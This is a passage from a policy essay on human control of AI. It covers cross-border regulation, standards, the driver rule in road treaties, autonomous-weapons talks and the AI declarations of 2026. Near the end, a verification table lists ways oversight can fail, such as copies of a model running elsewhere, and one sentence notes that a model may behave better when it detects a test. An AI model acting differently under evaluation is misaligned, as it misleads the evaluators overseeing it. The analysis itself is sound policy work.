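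Two American laws in the study show when requirements actually conflict. Arkansas requires public bodies to adopt policies under which an employee always makes the final decision. Montana requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to have a way to restore human control quickly. An agent that settled benefit claims by itself would break a rule like Arkansas's, even if someone watched it closely, but it could meet a requirement like Montana's. A supplier who wanted one product to satisfy both kinds of rule would have to have a person make each final decision, and would lose much of the time the agent saves.

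### Separate versions

After the rules in the EU were revised in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot driver assistance could do there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. Carmakers have good reasons to build one model, but software lets a firm switch off a function by location.

Researchers disagree about how easily firms can follow one jurisdiction's AI rules without applying them everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both positions. Christoph argues that AI differs from data protection. To comply with the GDPR, firms rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and it made no sense to keep weaker systems for other countries. With AI, a firm can usually keep the same model while giving European customers full documentation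 and everyone else the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because rules on reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model. Iradukunda had gone further in 2025, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models all apply to the model itself. On that view, the cost of customising a model for each market makes the code a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

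Whether one jurisdiction's requirement changes what a developer does elsewhere depends largely on what it requires. A developer can send a risk report to EU regulators alone. But if it retrains a model because an evaluation found the model dangerous, it would have to deliberately keep the dangerous version to sell that version elsewhere.

### Moving the activity

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to where the rules are weakest. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. It argued it didn't need one because a person sat in each car to monitor it and take over. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, whose governor had welcomed them. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Nobody can show that a Californian permit would have saved her, but Arizona's residents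 bore a risk that California had tried to regulate.

Arbitrage works less well when a law applies to everything sold in a jurisdiction, wherever it was made. The AI Act covers imported systems, so a company that moves its programmers from Berlin to Dubai still has to comply if it sells in Berlin. Siegmann and Anderljung think that moving an existing factory to escape the Act would rarely be worthwhile, though the Act might influence where a company builds its next one. They expect more movement if the EU regulated research, whether or not a product reached the market. Similarly, a rule requiring oversight of training runs at laboratories inside one country would give those laboratories a reason to train elsewhere, unless it also covered models that other laboratories sold in that country.

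### Is the Brussels effect holding?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly counts against the idea that the AI Act would set the rules worldwide. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers of language models still follow the GDPR's terminology, but only Mistral, a French company, explicitly refers to the AI Act. This is weak evidence about human oversight, though, because privacy policies are an unlikely place to find it discussed.

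Governments have also been slow to copy the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, singles out Peru as a follower and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. South Korea's law, which has a category of "high-impact" uses, seems at least as similar to the Act. But similarity doesn't prove influence, because two governments may reach the same answer to the same problem. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the AI Act as influencing countries outside the rich world, as the GDPR did, and reports critics' concern that such rules don't fit those countries' economies or capacity to enforce them.

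Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen address at least three of these four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

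In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Crum (2025) concludes that the EU AI Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions try out rules and revise them as they learn from each other. If so, other countries may borrow parts of the Act once they have seen how it works.

It is too early to say whether firms will extend the EU's human oversight requirements to the rest of the world or comply only in Europe. The EU's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so no firm yet has a compliant version. The postponement has weakened the rules' influence outside Europe by removing the incentive to build one.

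### Legislators who give way

The EU's postponement is also the clearest example of a legislature delaying its own rule. Officially, the EU delayed because standards and authorities were not ready. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, instead emphasises heavy lobbying by industry and member states. It places the delay in the context of a race in which the United States seeks "global dominance" in AI and China wants to use AI throughout its economy. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes European leaders who feared Europe would fall behind and called for a pause.

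These explanations can both be true. The standards really were missing, and a government that fears competition will find that a convenient reason to wait. If lack of preparation was the main reason for the delay, the duties should start in 2027, but if it was competition, the pressure for another delay will return as long as American rules stay looser.

### Pressure on American states

A larger power can try to change other jurisdictions' rules by offering or withholding something they need. The EU has done this by making access to its market depend on compliance with its rules. The US federal government, by contrast, is using money and lawsuits to push states towards fewer rules. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

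Congress has so far refused to override state laws on AI in general. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the other routes the administration then tried. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme's funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation.

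Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it. The timing suggests that this pressure contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, before the executive order. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws. Even if EPIC is right, the threat of a long lawsuit can persuade a state to give up a law it might have successfully defended.

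Bills in Congress have become narrower. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, would set national rules for the largest developers, including independent audits and incident reports. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate those who use AI, so the rights to human review in Colorado and California would probably survive. Much would depend on how broadly courts interpret "developer".

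By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of November, there was still no federal statute overriding state AI laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, now wants the bill to set a minimum standard that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place.

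Whether a federal rule is a floor or a ceiling matters more than whether there is one rule or fifty. A ceiling gives developers a single rule, but it stops states like California from requiring more if that rule proves too weak. A floor sets a minimum standard and lets states go further, so some differences remain. Firms might then follow the rules of the strictest large state everywhere, an American version of the Brussels effect. California is the likely candidate because, as Kyrychenko and colleagues point out, its AI laws apply to companies with users in the state, wherever the companies are based.

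### Technical standards

Standards can make firms' practices more similar without a treaty or changes to national laws. Experts from several countries agree on a standard that specifies, for instance, what an override function must do. A vendor can then build its product to that standard once, and regulators or customers in each country can accept the result as evidence of good practice.

Europe's standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It requires attention to how quickly a person must react and covers cases where nobody could intervene in real time. DIN also lists a section on testing for automation bias. This could make the standard more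 useful than Article 14, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias.

The draft oversight standard still has several steps to go. A firm that follows a European standard can presume that it complies with the AI Act only once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. The first standard written to support the Act, on quality management, came out in July 2026, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed it as "Not Harmonized" shortly before publication. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European standards bodies decided in 2025 to save time by letting certain AI standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well, and dealing with comments in the next edition. If they treat the oversight standard this way, firms will get it sooner, but with known faults.

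Standards bodies outside the EU are already taking up the draft. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the British edition, although Britain has no equivalent of Article 14. In March, Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), approved a project to adopt the European text unchanged. Serbia has an unusually strong reason to follow because it is a candidate for EU membership.

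A worldwide counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, is in preparation. Its public enquiry ran until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). It is meant for organisations of every type. ISS's *Information technology* (2025) describes its content as guidance, whereas the European draft contains requirements. Firms in Seoul and Denver could use it to design similar controls and train overseers in similar ways, but an auditor would find it harder to fail a firm for ignoring guidance than for breaching a requirement.

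Standards are therefore most likely to align the parts of oversight that a vendor builds once, such as alerts, logs and stop buttons. They can also describe how many cases a person can sensibly review, but an employer in a country without an oversight law can buy the certified tool and assign no one to oversee it.

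## Has any rule of human control been adopted worldwide?

No rule requiring human control of machines binds every country. The closest is the requirement that every vehicle have a driver, set by two road traffic treaties in 1949 and 1968, long before self-driving cars were on sale. States have discussed a similar rule for weapons for more than ten years but have not adopted one. For nuclear weapons and other military decisions, there are only short statements by a few governments.

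### A driver for every vehicle

The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 requires every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. To make it easier to drive abroad, countries agreed to apply this and other basic rules and to admit each other's vehicles and drivers. The Vienna Convention of 1968 repeats the requirement and adds that drivers must always be in a position to carry out the manoeuvres required of them.

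About 100 states have joined the 1949 treaty and about 90 have joined the 1968 treaty, with many belonging to both. The 1949 treaty binds the United States and Japan, and the 1968 treaty binds most of the EU, including Germany. Neither binds mainland China.

States had little reason to resist the rule in 1949, because lorries could not drive themselves anyway. Nobody had to settle what "able to control" meant until computers began to steer. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in 2012 that a car probably satisfies the 1949 treaty if a human is able to intervene in its operation. That reading allows a person on the loop, while a stricter one requires someone to be driving.

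### Making room for driverless cars

The parties to the 1968 treaty loosened the rule in two steps. An amendment in force since March 2016 allows systems that steer or brake if they meet UN vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The treaty still requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but since a second amendment took effect in July 2022, an automated driving system satisfies this requirement while in use if it complies with national technical rules and national law. Each state can therefore decide whether to allow such systems in place of a human driver.

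The second amendment applies only inside the country whose laws the system meets. A driverless lorry that is legal in Germany does not gain the right to enter Austria, although the treaty was originally meant to let vehicles cross borders.

The 1949 treaty kept its old wording because an amendment similar to the 2016 change to the 1968 treaty never came into force. Procedure may partly explain the difference. Under the 1968 treaty, an amendment passes unless a third of the parties object within a year, so a government that ignores the proposal in effect accepts it. The 1949 treaty requires two thirds of its parties to actively accept an amendment, which is hard to achieve for an old agreement that few ministries think about.

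A separate UN forum writes technical rules for vehicles. Its Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep to their lane on motorways by themselves. The driver must stay ready to take over, and normally gets at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop. The forum then drafted a broader regulation that also covers vehicles with nobody at the wheel, and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. Under the draft, manufacturers must make a documented case that the system is safe, undergo audits and report how their vehicles perform on the road. Each country would still decide where driverless taxis may run.

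### Did the driver rule slow Europe down?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. In China, Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, and it reported a similar number of weekly rides in autumn 2025. Germany passed one of the first national laws on driverless vehicles in 2021, but at the end of 2025 Europe still had mostly pilot projects, many with a safety driver on board.

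| | Treaty that binds it | Driver rule | Driverless services at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1949 | Original wording | Large taxi services in several cities |
| China | Neither | None from a treaty | Large taxi services in several cities |
| Germany | 1968 | Loosened in 2016 and 2022 | Pilot projects |
| Japan | 1949 | Original wording | A few small services |

The treaties do not explain these differences. The unamended rule still binds the United States, yet it is not among the slowest countries. The old wording did not stop Germany either, which passed its 2021 law a year before the amendment that clearly permits driverless vehicles took effect. The rule did have some influence on timing, since a German law that let drivers turn their attention away from the road came in 2017, the year after the first amendment. But it cannot explain why Europe was still behind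 after the rule no longer applied there.

There are better explanations. American manufacturers certify for themselves that a car meets federal safety standards, and Waymo's taxis kept their steering wheels and pedals, so Waymo did not need federal approval for a new kind of vehicle. In the EU, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and a 2022 regulation limited approvals of driverless systems to 1,500 vehicles per type per year. Alphabet and Baidu could afford to lose money on taxis for many years, and Europe had no developer with comparable resources. Arizona and Wuhan wanted to host the industry. Four countries are too few to separate these causes, but I think the companies mattered most, since a firm with a working system could have applied to run it in Germany from 2021.

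All three regions kept some human oversight when they allowed driverless vehicles, but none of these requirements came from the treaties. California requires a communication link between a driverless test vehicle and a remote operator. Chinese guidelines of December 2023 call for at least one remote operator for every three driverless taxis. German law requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. Waymo's remote staff respond when a car requests guidance in an unclear situation, and the company told American senators in February 2026 that some of those staff work in the Philippines.

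The treaties have also played no visible part in enforcement. Both let a country take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but none has done so over driverless cars. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, and then dragged her along the road. Within weeks a California regulator used its power over permits to suspend the company's driverless operations, which no party to the 1949 convention had tried to stop.

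### The dispute over meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human action. Suppose a commander sends out a drone to destroy any radar vehicle it finds in an area of ten square kilometres during the next two hours. People could be said to control it in at least three senses. A person could approve each strike ("in the loop"), or supervise the drone and be able to call it off ("on the loop"). The commander's choice of target type, area and time might also count as control, even with no contact after launch.

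The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Campaigners use it to mean the human judgement they think any use of force should require. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude an operator who presses a button without knowing what he is attacking, but states have never agreed on what else the phrase requires. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can allow all three arrangements. In 2018 China supported a ban on using autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover a weapon with a working off switch.

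Supporters of a treaty argue that the laws of war assume a human decision. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. These duties fall on states and people, not on machines. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN talks, said the resulting worry is about gaps in accountability. If the drone mistakes an ambulance for a radar vehicle, the commander may say that he gave a lawful order, and the programmer may say that she never chose the target.

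Opponents reply that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. At a meeting in September 2026, Russia added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. There is also a practical military reason to resist requiring approval for each strike, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, which makes a drone that needs permission to fire useless.

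Much of this depends on whether a commander who sets limits in advance can foresee what the weapon will hit. In an empty stretch of sea, the only objects that look like warships may be warships, so the limits may be enough. In a town they probably aren't, because civilians move about and the situation can change completely in two hours. This favours a rule that varies with the circumstances, which is hard to write precisely.

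### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draw up elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding whether the agreement would be binding.

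The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, states would limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human involvement, and people would have to be able to deactivate it in time, or it would need a mechanism to disable itself. States would also train operators and try to prevent automation bias. The draft did not require a person to approve each attack.

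The experts adopted a final report in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's affirmation that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but lists what Russia, the United States and others weakened. The final report no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, or to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Its scope narrowed from international law in general to the laws of war.

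The text had lost much of its practical content, according to delegates' statements in the United Nations transcript. France listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its mission among the points still missing. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. But the United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance. Italy said people could exercise that judgment and control "directly or indirectly", which could include a commander who only sets the limits.

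The group did agree on a working definition. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a session shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended use. A weapon that chooses among all objects in a category meets the definition, even though people chose the category. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a specific group of targets that the attackers identified themselves, such as a particular formation. The drone sent after "any radar vehicle" would therefore count as an autonomous weapon.

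At the same session, Türkiye said that, in its view, the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control throughout a weapon's use. It added that the report should not require states to share source code or training data. The chair agreed to put the statement on record. A state could therefore join the consensus on human control while denying that it had taken on a new duty.

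### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with this text. Campaigners' counts of support measured different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Automated Decision Research had also recorded 130 states, inside and outside the convention, as generally in favour of a binding agreement. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a third figure. Jurist, a legal news service, describes those 98 states more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

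None of these numbers was enough under the consensus rule. Lex International, a foundation that supports a treaty, had named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Jurist reports that at the conference the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was sufficient. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

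On 21 November the parties instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The new mandate does go further than the earlier one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But any party can still refuse to make the instrument binding in 2028, just as Russia and the United States could in 2026.

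Requiring consensus does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 the same convention adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the major military powers later joined it. The protocol was easier to accept than a rule on autonomy because it covered one specific kind of weapon and armies did not depend on such lasers.

Supporters could also leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as other states did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would remove the veto and could produce a much stricter rule. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. South Africa, which wanted a mandate to negotiate, and South Korea both warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. A treaty without the main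 producers of autonomous weapons might still make such weapons less respectable and discourage exports to its members, but it wouldn't put American or Russian drones under human control.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed in principle on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's summary of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. The summary also said that both sides should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. It is a political statement, not a treaty, and it sets up no inspections. Britain, France and the United States had already made a broader pledge in 2022 to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons.

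The three-country pledge is more useful than the Lima statement because it includes the word "informing". On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. If software had replaced Petrov and passed the warning up as confirmed, a human leader would still have made the final decision, but based on false information and with only minutes to think. The Lima statement would not cover that substitution. It also leaves open how much time the leader must have, and whether AI may recommend a strike or choose the targets.

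Even so, leaders may be more likely to keep to this statement than to a more ambitious one. They have strong reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves, because an accidental launch could destroy their country and delegating the decision would reduce their power. They therefore gave up very little in Lima, so the statement is weak evidence that they would accept human control where it meant losing a military advantage.

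### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) relies on that interview and quotes neither a joint text nor a Chinese official. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

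Bessent described the agreement's scope in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved. Only the first version would cover a drone's attack on a single truck, which is a military decision but hardly a major operation.

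The word "involved" is even looser. Suppose a president orders an air campaign, and software picks 1,000 targets and directs the strikes with no further approval. If the president's order counts as human involvement, the agreement allows nearly everything that campaigners in Geneva want to ban. If the agreement requires a human decision for each strike, it goes further than anything in the experts' draft, and both armies would have to change how they plan to use some of their weapons.

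The conference in Geneva ended early on the day after Bessent's interview, with the United States still opposed to a mandate for a binding treaty. A government can, without contradiction, tell its own forces to keep people involved and refuse to let other states define what that means or hold it to the promise. But until the two governments publish a text, other countries and most of the officers who would have to carry out the promises cannot tell what either government has promised.

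### Precision, reach and checking

| | What people must do | States covered | Exceptions | International checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver rule | Drive the vehicle and be able to control it | About 100 under one treaty and 90 under the other, all bound | Since 2022, parties to the 1968 treaty can let an automated system count as the driver | No inspections; states may go to court |
| Experts' text on weapons, 2026 | Exercise control and human judgment | 128 agreed to the report; it binds none of them | The form of control remains largely open | None |
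| Lima statement, 2024 | Keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | 2, by political statement | Does not mention warning systems or planning | None |
| Shenzhen agreement, 2026 | Be "involved" | 2, on terms not yet public | Possibly everything short of a "major" operation | None announced |

The driver rule was the most precise of the four and the only one that bound many states. It could be precise because it described what everyone already did. The weapons text won the support of 128 countries only after they had removed much of the guidance an officer would need to comply with it. Two countries could in principle be far more exact than 128, since they have fewer interests to reconcile, but the United States and China have not been.

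Cars are also easier to check than weapons. A police officer can see whether anyone is in the driver's seat. An inspector who examined a captured drone might learn that it could attack by itself, but not whether an operator had approved its last strike. The same drone could operate with approval one day and, after a change of settings, without it the next. Logs could show whether an operator had approved a strike, if the inspector could trust them, but armies would have to reveal how they choose targets, and Türkiye objected even to an expectation that states would share code. A limit on what a weapon can do would be easier to verify than a promise about how its owner uses it, but it would also forbid more.

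Once companies could run taxis without drivers, keeping the driver rule meant paying a person for every taxi, and states relaxed the rule or interpreted it loosely. None of the military commitments has yet been tested in this way. A commander whose drones lose their radio link has a more urgent reason to give up human control than a taxi company had, and so does a government that expects its enemy to give it up first.

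## What have states agreed on advanced AI, and could they enforce it?

The only binding treaty on civilian AI lets each party decide how much oversight is enough. The main agreements that governments reached in 2026 are political statements that no court can enforce, though some include commitments an inspector could check, such as having a working way to shut a model down.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

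The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Japan and Canada followed in 2025. The convention binds only signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members.

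Each party to the treaty must have rules on transparency and oversight that suit the setting and the risk, and must offer people a remedy when AI violates their human rights. These duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a party may choose its own measures to address the risks. The treaty does not cover defence, lets parties exempt national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. A state could therefore ratify it without changing how anyone trains a frontier model. The parties report to a joint conference, which has no inspectors.

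### The declarations of autumn 2026

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, states that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it at its launch, and it remains open to others. The first signatories included Germany, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

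The call is for mandatory testing before release and for companies to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. UN members are asked only to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds, which are still undefined. Any of these governments could require testing at home without waiting for the others.

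On 6 October the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. Thirteen states sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. The legal scholar Yuval Shany summarises it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* and calls it welcome but deficient in several ways. The preamble lists "meaningful human oversight" alongside transparency, accountability and access to remedies. The operative paragraphs call on states to consider human rights when writing their own AI rules and to allow for differences in national capacity. The council's resolutions are not legally binding.

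Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Only five of the governments had also signed the September call at its launch.

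Under the declaration, developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can "shut down model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. This is the most concrete form of human oversight in any of the 2026 agreements, although the declaration does not use that phrase. The commitment also covers a model's development, which most laws on the use of AI do not. The text gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" in brackets as examples, so a company that can restrict a model but not stop it might claim to have complied. The declaration sets no deadline, test or penalty.

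The other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in keeping with existing practice. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories merely recognise the value of sharing information on serious incidents and of exploring whether they need a mechanism for it.

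Two weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a "Paris Call for AI Security", apparently the same text. He spoke by video to a summit in Bridgetown that Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. At the summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He wants it ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human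 control.

### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, while Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At a summit in Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they could not agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's statement, which calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, and the statement from China's State Council, which calls it the "AI Dialogue".

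The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what the two sides would tell each other. By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose AI agents from a Chinese laboratory accidentally got into an American hospital's network. A quick call from Beijing could stop Washington from treating the break-in as an attack. But calling would mean admitting that a Chinese company had lost control of its system, so officials might wait until they were sure, which could be too late to prevent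 that mistake.

A channel like this can be useful even if neither side trusts the other, because both want to avoid a war over a misunderstanding. But it doesn't let either side find out how the other supervises its developers. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods is easier than sharing results, because results would reveal what each side's models can do.

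When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi's statement covers more than the military decisions that Bessent described afterwards, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's own view and mentions neither a military agreement nor a November round of the dialogue. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations to control or suppress the technology.

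| Agreement | Who agreed | What it requires of human control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include the US, Britain, Japan and the EU | Oversight rules that suit the setting and the risk | Binding on those that ratify it |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | AI stays under human direction, oversight and control | None |
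| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | 2 countries | Nothing specific | None |
| Resolution 63/15, October 2026 | UN Human Rights Council, without a vote | "Meaningful human oversight", in the preamble | None |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies at signing | Developers can shut down models within their control | None |
| Bridgetown call, November 2026 | A summit hosted by Barbados and the UN | Support for an initiative on human control of frontier models | None |

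### What leaves evidence

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months and use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors would have plenty of evidence to find. Human oversight is harder to verify, because a reviewer who approves a loan refusal without reading the file leaves the same record as one who read every page.

| Promise | What an inspector can examine | How it can still fail |
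|---|---|---|
| No large training run without permission | Chips, power use, records of what the chips did | The run takes place at an undeclared site |
| A working shutdown mechanism | An unannounced test | Copies of the model run elsewhere |
| Access for evaluators | Whether they got in, and which model they saw | The company uses a different version |
| Complete logs | Whether anyone changed them later | Some events never entered the log |
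| Incident reports | Reports, staff accounts, signs of harm outside the company | Only the company noticed the incident |
| Attentive overseers | Time per case, planted errors | People try harder when they expect a test |
| Overseers who dare to overrule | Past overrides, confidential interviews | Staff fear their managers and don't admit it |

A shutdown mechanism is among the easiest of these to test. An inspector can arrive unannounced, pick a training run or a group of agents working inside the company, ask the staff to halt it, and time them. She would also ask who is authorized to order a halt at night. The test shows that staff can stop the system, but not that they would if a halt cost the company millions.

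Logs need some protection against later editing. The developer can compute a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log, and deposit it with the inspector. The code reveals nothing about the log's contents. If a dispute arises, the developer hands over the log, and the inspector checks that it still produces the same code. Fingerprints can also show whether the model that evaluators tested is the one the company later released. However, a model may behave better when it detects a test, so evaluators may still misjudge how the released model will behave.

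An inspector can measure an overseer's attention by planting errors in the queue, but only with the employer's help. The overseer's courage is even harder to measure. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, professionals put their company's interests before their own sense of fairness, and no log would have recorded this.

### A draft agreement to halt larger training runs

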